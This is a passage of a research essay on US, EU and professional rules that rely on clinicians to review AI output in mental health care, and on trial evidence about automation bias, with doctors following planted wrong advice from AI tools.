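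The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a local provider, Family Service of Rhode Island, which supported the bill because over-dependence on AI could lead to "errant decision-making". The act took effect on passage in June 2026. Becker's gives the date as January 2027, perhaps confusing the act with the state's separate law on companion chatbots.

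Vermont's requirement sounds the most demanding. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve "any mental health services". The act leaves open whether approving a service means reading every message or judging a product suitable once, and the two would protect clients very differently. The act also lets private parties sue companies under consumer protection law. A state advisory council must report on professionals' use of AI by January 15, 2027, and might recommend a more precise requirement.

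Tennessee's law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it as a qualified mental health professional, and people can sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). Idaho (MultiState, *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*) and Nebraska (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*) passed similar restrictions.

Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Moen reports that the state also bars companies from selling what users type. A company that files a safety policy may gain a legal defence.

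Another group of laws regulates companion chatbots, which hold continuing personal conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that 12 such state laws share requirements for disclosure, protection of minors and responses to crises (*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. None of these shared requirements puts a clinician between the program and the user.

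California also came close to adopting an assistive-only rule. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 903, wanted to let AI support clinicians and do administrative work but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). The bill would also have banned advertising chatbots as therapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed another bill, AB 1979 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). The veto did not affect the state's companion-chatbot law.

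### The same idea in device law

American medical device law relies on clinicians to review the recommendations of some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a device if it meets certain conditions. The software must give its recommendations to a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must also be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A program that advises clients directly does not qualify for this exemption.

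The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, relaxing its position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against some of these programs where only one option is clinically appropriate. Companies therefore have somewhat more room to sell such tools to clinicians without the agency's review.

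The condition concerns what the software enables a professional to do, but it does not require evidence that busy professionals actually review the basis or notice when it is wrong. A psychologist can look up the references that a program like Psypilot shows, but she cannot see how its language model produced a suggestion. Any explanation the model gives is also generated text and may not describe the actual process.

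Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

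Reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it, and the article doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch. It also covers only some of the software used in mental health care. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment will often be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, but a program that only drafts session notes often will not be. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

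### What professional guidance adds

The American Psychological Association (APA) had a rule for computer-generated advice long before chatbots. Its ethics code makes psychologists responsible for how they apply and interpret an assessment, even if an automated service scores it. A psychologist who pasted a computer's interpretation of a personality test into her report would therefore be responsible if it was wrong. Psychologists must also choose automated services based on evidence that the program and its procedures are valid.

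The APA's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) applies much the same principle to newer tools. Under the guidance, psychologists should tell clients how they use AI, obtain informed consent, protect clients' data, watch for bias, and evaluate the accuracy of a tool's output. AI should support their professional judgement, and they remain responsible for the final decision. The guidance goes further than the Illinois act because a psychologist has to consider whether a tool is fit for its purpose before she starts approving its drafts. But few individual practitioners can test a model, so in practice they depend on evidence from the company that sells it.

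The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) gives the example of a program that has learned from many records of women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression, and then suggests that diagnosis for a 28-year-old who has never been pregnant. Any therapist who knows the client should catch that error. It also warns that a tool can go wrong because its input lacks some fact particular to the case. The output may still look plausible, so the therapist has to remember the missing fact.

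The letter tells therapists to review AI-generated text thoroughly before it enters a record or informs treatment, and names over-reliance as a risk. It also tells them to keep checking the tools, as often as the risk warrants. This guidance extends to bots that talk to clients, if the therapist recommended them. Utah thus expects therapists to monitor these conversations but, unlike Illinois, does not forbid them.

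### Blame without control

Making the clinician responsible could protect clients by encouraging her to be careful and by giving a harmed client somebody to complain about or sue. Critics of human oversight doubt that responsibility would make her more careful, and warn that having her to blame can let other people escape responsibility.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish set out part of this criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

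One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and they took much of the blame. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation normally flew the plane, and they lost control.

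A therapist who reviews AI drafts could easily end up in this position. A company chooses the model and can change it without telling her, as Cass apparently did with Tessa. Her employer may choose the product and set her caseload. If she misses an invented sentence in a fluent note at the end of a long day, Illinois law makes her fully responsible for it.

Rhode Island's wording avoids some of this unfairness, but if the clinician does not answer for the outputs, a harmed client needs a claim against the vendor, and the act does not create one. Colorado's consumer protection provisions expressly do not make a clinician liable for defects attributable to a developer or deployer, whose liability depends on existing consumer protection law. The clinician still has a separate duty to review outputs, so a court might have to decide whether an invented sentence in a note was a product defect,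 a failure of review, or both.

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, mostly about governments' use of algorithms, and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argues, requiring a human overseer can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. Officials and vendors can point to the overseer as the safeguard, then hold her responsible when she fails.

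Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine that justification. Under this approach, Illinois would have to test whether therapists catch errors in drafted treatment plans before it treated their approval as a safeguard. Therapy differs from many of the government decisions Green studied because a therapist may know the client well and can ask her about a doubtful point. Whether that raises the catch rate enough is an empirical question that the act does not settle.

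A defender of the clinician's role can reply that having a named, responsible person is still better than having none. A client can complain about her therapist to a licensing board, which can demand records and restrict or remove the therapist's licence. By contrast, no individual clinician had approved Tessa's dieting advice. The ability to complain is a good reason to keep someone answerable, but a weaker reason to expect fewer errors. The clinician also need not be the only one answerable. A law could hold the vendor responsible for the model and the employer responsible for giving the clinician time to check it.

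### What malpractice law rewards

The available evidence suggests that fear of a lawsuit may not make clinicians check AI recommendations more carefully. In American malpractice cases, courts generally consider whether a clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this encourages doctors to follow AI when it recommends standard treatment and to ignore it otherwise. Courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine, so researchers have mostly studied how members of the public would judge hypothetical ones.

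In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor who received AI advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. Rejecting the advice did not comparably improve their judgement of the doctor when the AI recommended unusual care.

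In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. That rose to 73 per cent when an AI system had found the bleed, and fell to 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too.

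These results give a clinician who worries about lawsuits a reason to agree with the program. If she overrules a correct warning, jurors may judge her more harshly than if she had worked alone, but they may be more forgiving if she and the program make the same error. Both experiments concerned doctors, and neither tested a therapist who approves a faulty note or treatment plan. But the radiologist's position closely resembles that of a therapist who dismisses a program's warning about a client's suicide risk because she knows the client and thinks the warning is wrong. If she is usually right, deferring to the program would make her care worse, but when she is wrong, the record will include the warning she dismissed.

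## How often do doctors follow wrong advice from AI?

Doctors who fear a lawsuit have some reason to agree with an AI program. Researchers have tested whether doctors follow wrong advice by deliberately adding errors to what the program tells them. Most of these experiments were in general medicine, and only a few covered mental health decisions, such as choosing an antidepressant or diagnosing autism. Wrong advice usually made doctors less accurate, but the drop ranged from about 11 percentage points in one trial to about 60 among inexperienced radiologists in another.

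### From cockpits to mammograms

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments, according to Aviation Today (2000). When the aid failed, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those without one. *Automation*, which describes a similar experiment, attributes such missed events to the aid itself rather than to general complacency. When the aid worked, people who had it did modestly better than those without it.

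Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. If clinicians resemble these pilots, a law that makes them fully responsible for a model's output may not make them check it better. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signals that had never appeared, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which hospital staff estimate how thoroughly they check.

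Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed experiments on programs that advise doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Those programs were much simpler than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received drugs they did not need in a tenth of cases.

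The best-known experiment since then is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions wrong.

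| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists caught. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half, and the inexperienced ones corrected about a fifth. The difference between the columns is harder to interpret, because it combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If a radiologist would have graded 65 per cent of the images correctly on her own, bad advice accounts for 20 points of her fall from 82 to 45 per cent, and the loss of good advice accounts for the other 17.

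Radiologists can be this easily misled and still do better with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two people read each image, or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with AI. The Swedish system was presumably wrong much less often than in 12 cases out of 40, so the radiologists using it had fewer chances to be misled.

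It is therefore tolerable for doctors to catch few of the program's mistakes if it rarely makes a serious one. The Swedish researchers could establish this for a program with one narrow job by following the women until any missed cancers appeared. Making the same argument for drafted treatment plans would require a comparable trial.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

The clearest test with a language model is a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional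 reference sources.

The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to 22 of the doctors, and into none of those given to the other 22. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the tests or other next steps the participant proposed.

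Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top-ranked diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second, a slightly wider adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The averages understate how much an error lowered scores on the case that contained it. Both groups saw sound advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole 14-point gap came from the other three, and a planted error lowered the score on its case by about 28 points. Some doctors also didn't look at the advice, as only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

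This is worrying for the safety case because these doctors were better prepared than most clinicians. Most of the psychotherapy providers whom Blease and colleagues surveyed had no recent training in AI. These doctors had twenty hours of it, including practice in critical evaluation, and the training did not stop them from following wrong advice. A second trial by the team behind the first, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tests whether a reminder at the right moment works better.

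Errors in half of all cases are far more than a doctor would meet in practice, and it is not obvious which way this distorts the result. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but a doctor who has just seen 50 good recommendations has less reason to read the next one closely than a doctor who has just noticed a bad one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures. It also describes people who followed an automated aid even after opening the information that showed it was wrong.

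### Is it the machine, or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information from any source. A doctor may go wrong in the same way after reading a misleading referral letter or hearing a colleague's confident but wrong opinion. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed with sound advice from ChatGPT, so they cannot tell how much of the harm arose because the advice came from a machine.

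A third group of doctors could settle this if they read the same planted errors, word for word, but believed that a human consultant had written them. If they scored as badly as the doctors who thought they were reading ChatGPT, the objection would be right and "automation bias" would be the wrong name. If they scored better, believing that the advice came from AI would be part of the problem. A fourth group with no advice would show how many doctors go wrong on these cases unaided, which the trial also leaves open.

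The objection weakens the case against relying on review less than it might seem to. An assistive-only rule needs clinicians to notice the model's errors, and when a doctor misses one, it doesn't help the patient that the doctor would have believed a colleague too. The objection matters more for choosing remedies, because if doctors defer to any plausible text, warning them about AI in particular will probably achieve little. A colleague also advises only on the occasional difficult case, while a model can advise on every case and may repeat the same mistake for thousands of doctors.

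A Spanish experiment comes close to having the missing fourth group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately hard. In some consultations, chosen at random, a second program listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the doctor never saw.

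This design shows how often doctors reach the program's wrong answer without its help. When the program's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 38.8 per cent of consultations, compared with 55.8 per cent for doctors who could see it. A study without the hidden suggestions would have attributed all of the 55.8 per cent to the program, although seeing the suggestion accounted for at most 17 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), so it could be due to chance.

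The 38.8 per cent is also a rough guide to how many errors a reviewer might miss because she would have made them herself. Doctors and the program often made the same mistake independently, presumably because some cases point towards the wrong disease.

Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their final three more often with the program (74.6 per cent of consultations) than without it (62.3 per cent). But the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the comparison favours the program more than a comparison with ordinary practice would. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the program.

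### What doctors learn when the patient's outcome contradicts the AI

A clinician who accepts bad advice might still discover the mistake when her patients don't respond as the program predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising doctors recruited online. In the first, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

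The labels had no bearing on recovery. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The doctors could have worked this out from the results they saw, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the evidence. In the second experiment the drug had no effect on anyone, but the doctors again trusted the labels and failed to realise this.

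Part of the explanation is that following the labels produces evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose a doctor treats 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others, and 19 or 20 of the first group recover, compared with 13 or 14 of the second. The labels look accurate, but the first group did better only because more of them received the drug. To detect the error, she has to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, and only three patients in the first group were untreated.

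In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly changed how the labels affected their treatment decisions. This suggests that sceptical doctors are not necessarily safer reviewers. However, the doctors could not examine a patient or read a history, and they had no prior knowledge of the disease because it was invented, so they lacked most of what a clinician would normally use to overrule a program. On the other hand, they got instant and unambiguous results, whereas a therapist may wait months to learn whether a treatment has worked and may never learn what would have happened without it.

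### When the sources seem to agree

Tools for clinicians increasingly show references so that the reader can check an answer. American device law exempts software whose basis a professional can independently review, for the same reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, the doctor saw the answer from a system called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctor then judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed the original choice.

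The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so CORA clearly helped on average. But in the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (64.6 per cent).

In those 48 cases, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 (92 per cent) when no source seemed to them to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) when at least one did. The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It may partly arise because doctors who are already half persuaded by a wrong answer read the sources more generously.

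Checking the sources was a good way for the doctors to decide whether to trust CORA. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they found no support. The check failed when they saw support for a wrong answer, because a passage can be genuine and relevant but still misleading. A psychologist who looks up the references behind a suggestion from a tool like Psypilot is doing what the tool's makers ask. She will catch invented or irrelevant references, but checking may make her less safe if the reference is sound and the suggestion is still wrong for her client.

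In an earlier trial, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians advice from an AI system, and systematically biased advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *From model failure to system harm* reports that images meant to explain the system's predictions did not significantly protect the clinicians from the biased advice.

### Doctors who were not misled

Some results suggest, however, that clinicians can resist wrong advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere on diagnosing skin disease from images. Primary care clinicians and people with no medical training saw an AI prediction either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. The untrained people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right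 or wrong, and were more confident in their wrong answers when they saw one. The clinicians were not misled by incorrect assistance, and did best with the prediction alone.

Orson Xu, who led the work, thinks that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while an untrained person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. His view supports two premises of the safety case, because it suggests that laypeople are badly placed to notice a model's errors and that professionals are well placed to do so.

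Xu's account cannot be complete, though. The dermatology doctors who used CORA had also settled on an answer before they saw the system's, and many still abandoned their own. They knew more about skin disease than primary care clinicians do, so lack of expertise does not explain the difference. The form of the advice may explain it. A textbook passage carries its author's authority, so doctors may find it harder to dismiss than an explanation written by the model.

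The largest piece of contrary evidence comes from real hospitals. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. Before the consultation, PreA interviewed the patient for about three and a half minutes, then gave the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A third of the patients, chosen at random, did not use it, and their specialists received only the patient's age and sex.

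Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter when patients had used the chatbot PreA, averaging 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Tao and colleagues were concerned that specialists might just adopt the chatbot's assessments, so they checked the clinical notes. A classifier trained to identify the notes of patients who had used PreA did little better than guessing. They also compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately, and found no significant difference in any of them. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt what the model had written.

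That conclusion is too strong if the question is whether doctors catch errors. The researchers planted no errors and did not count how many of PreA's errors the specialists corrected. If PreA's suggestions were mostly right, a specialist who copied them and one who thought independently would write much the same note. If specialists copied a few wrong diagnoses from the report, the overall results for more than a thousand patients would barely change. Many notes also left the relevant part blank, so there was nothing to compare with the report.

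Other figures from the same trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each one. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. The trial shows that specialists can work with such reports quickly without their notes changing in any obvious way. That is reassuring about wholesale copying, but how often they catch errors in the reports remains unknown.

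### What the averages hide

Several teams have pooled trials of doctors working with language models. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found that accuracy improved by 0.20 standard deviations. This small gain would put the typical doctor with a model ahead of about 58 per cent of doctors without one.

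Results from 2026 are similar. *From model failure to system harm* describes a meta-analysis that found possible benefits that depended on the task, and substantial uncertainty across outcomes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two further reviews in which doctors using a model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. It warns that many of the underlying studies are at risk of bias and that disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In one recent trial, a model that European regulators had cleared for diagnosis saved rheumatologists time but did not make them more accurate (*AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, MedPage Today, 2026).

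These results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. An average gain combines the cases in which the model's advice improved a doctor's decision with those in which it made the decision worse, and it is positive whenever the improvements outweigh the harm. A health service deciding whether to buy a tool should care most about this average. A legislature that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's mistakes needs to know how often the advice makes their decisions worse, which most trials do not report separately.

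### Does the reviewer still know better?

The safety case assumes that the clinician reviewing a model's work is better than the model at the task, or at least good enough to recognise its mistakes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already cast doubt on this. It compared doctors who had GPT-4 and their usual reference sources with doctors who had only the usual sources. The first group scored 76 per cent and the second 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did.

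Doctors seem to use the models better now, but they still do worse with AI than the AI does alone. In the 2026 *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult cases. Those without AI were right 37.2 per cent of the time and those with it 57.5 per cent, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 per cent. The AI rarely led participants into errors, and they lost the most accuracy by not taking its good advice.

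*Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) also reports a large gap between Microsoft AI's system and doctors. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

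If the doctor's mistakes and the system's are unrelated, then in about 42 of every 100 emergency cases the system is right and the doctor would have been wrong, while in about 9 the reverse is true. If she overruled the system every time she disagreed with it, she would lose far more correct diagnoses than she gained. She improves on the system only if she can recognise some of the 9 without overruling it in too many of the 42.

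Combining people with programs often fails in this way. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, not all of them medical, and found that people with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises their results and notes that the shortfall was greatest in decision-making tasks. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, quoted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, likewise found that combining clinicians with AI rarely gives the full benefit of both.

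There are good reasons to keep the doctor involved. Noticing a mistake can be easier than finding the answer. The therapist in Utah's example does not need great diagnostic skill to see that a woman who has never been pregnant does not have postnatal depression. Doctors and AI may also be good at different things. In the skin disease experiment, AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image contained atypical symptoms or unrelated features.

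Simulated and written cases also favour the model, because all the relevant information can be obtained by reading or asking. These experiments leave out what a clinician learns in person, such as seeing a patient wince or knowing that he always plays down his symptoms. That knowledge should give clinicians a larger advantage in therapy than in most of medicine, since a therapist may have spent dozens of hours with the same person.

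The evidence therefore supports a narrower role for the reviewing clinician than the safety case does. She is well placed to catch errors when the advice conflicts with information she has and the model lacks. Her approval adds much less protection against errors of general medical knowledge, where the strongest systems now do better than generalist doctors, and her corrections there may sometimes make the advice worse.

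### Does relying on a tool erode the skill to check it?

All of these experiments test doctors who trained without AI. Over time, a doctor who reviews AI advice may lose the skill needed to catch its mistakes. The evidence most often cited for this is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible adenomas on the screen as the camera moves.

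The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The obvious interpretation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI's highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

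This is a single study with a weak design. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so other changes over the same period, such as healthier patients or busier clinics, could explain the fall. Sánchez classes the result as a signal for further research, not a demonstrated effect, which seems right. The study also doesn't show whether the loss lasts, or whether regular practice without the tool would restore the skill.

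Patients did benefit while the tool was switched on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, computer assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The decline in doctors' unassisted performance matters mainly when the tool is unavailable or wrong, and an assistive-only rule keeps a clinician in place for those occasions.

Lost skill would probably also worsen automation bias. In the skin disease experiment, the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it, and in the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often. Clinicians whose own judgement has weakened would become more like them. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that if AI takes over routine cases, doctors will be left with only the hardest ones while their expertise declines.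 This is an argument rather than a finding, but most clinicians learn what a normal case looks like by seeing easy ones.

Clinicians who review a program's work can lose skill at diagnosis, and those who let it write their notes may also remember less about their patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. Forgetting would be a problem for a therapist who has no recording of the session, because she has to check the note against her memory.

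## Do mental health decisions show the same pattern?

Wrong advice also misleads clinicians making mental health decisions, although the evidence is more limited than in general medicine. Four experiments cover antidepressants, summaries of psychiatric notes, decisions in primary care, and autism. In two, the researchers wrote the advice themselves. A third described an imaginary tool, and the fourth used a small language model that labels sentences but does not write them. None used a program like ChatGPT. Some clinicians also undervalued good advice, which is another way for review to fail.

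### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. It ran in August 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each clinician chose drugs in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients with depression. The patient descriptions gave the length of the illness, a drug that had already failed, and a medical reason to avoid certain others.

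Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning system (a program that learns from past data to make predictions). The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves. Eight were good and four were bad. One bad recommendation put venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favour other drugs for such patients.

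Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones. Advice from the simulated system did not improve the clinicians' choices, which averaged 0.357 without it and 0.356 with it. The system alone would have scored 0.667.

That average combines two opposite effects. Good recommendations raised the score to 0.384, a rise that could be due to chance, while bad ones lowered it to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. The drop was about twice as large as the rise, but good recommendations were twice as common, so the two effects cancelled out.

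These clinicians did not accept every recommendation. They would have scored 1 in the scenarios with good advice if they had always followed it, but they ignored most of it, and they still followed some of the bad advice. Their confidence was about the same after bad advice as with no advice, averaging 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5.

Some recommendations came with an explanation. One kind listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction. Another gave prescribing rules from specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The score was lowest, at 0.262, when a bad recommendation came with the list of features, the only combination that did significantly worse than no advice. With the prescribing rules instead, the score was 0.327. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that a short, simple explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive.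 That is plausible, but the scores are too close together across explanation types to establish that the list was worse than no explanation.

Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy and higher confidence, which suggests that the low figure did not reflect healthy scepticism. Two-thirds of the recommendations were good, and a clinician who rejects nearly all of them loses those along with the bad third.

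### When clinicians distrust everything

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) measured this distrust directly in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*. They asked 83 Canadian psychiatrists, 58 per cent of them still in training, to read the notes from four visits by an invented patient, Jane Smith, who had depression and social anxiety. After each note, the psychiatrists saw a short summary of it and a treatment recommendation. Both groups saw the same text, but the researchers told half of the psychiatrists that AI had produced it and the other half that Jane's own psychiatrist had.

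The researchers varied the quality of the tool's output from visit to visit. On the second visit, the tool recommended lowering the dose of a drug that was helping Jane. On the third, the summary left out her side effects and serious stresses in her life. On the fourth, both the summary and the recommendation were bad.

Psychiatrists rated the summaries 3.07 out of 5 on average when they thought AI had written them and 3.48 when they thought a colleague had. The gap was about the same for good and bad summaries. They rated sound recommendations 3.13 if they thought AI wrote them and 3.61 if they thought a colleague did, but they rated bad recommendations poorly regardless of the supposed author.

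Distrust of this kind can look like careful review. Suppose a program drafts 100 treatment suggestions and ten are unsound. A psychiatrist who rejects all 100 catches every unsound suggestion but loses the 90 sound ones, so her clients are no better off than if she had never used the program. If one of the 90 pointed out a drug interaction that she had overlooked, the client loses that protection. Reviewing well requires telling sound suggestions from unsound ones, and a psychiatrist who is merely a little more suspicious of everything will reject more of both.

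The psychiatrists in this experiment distinguished good recommendations from bad ones fairly well, rating them 3.37 and 1.80 respectively. They did less well with summaries, rating good ones 3.60 and bad ones 2.95. Summaries that omitted important problems scored close to the middle of the scale even though the psychiatrists had just read the full note. In practice, psychiatrists use summaries to avoid reading the whole note, so they would probably notice even fewer omissions.

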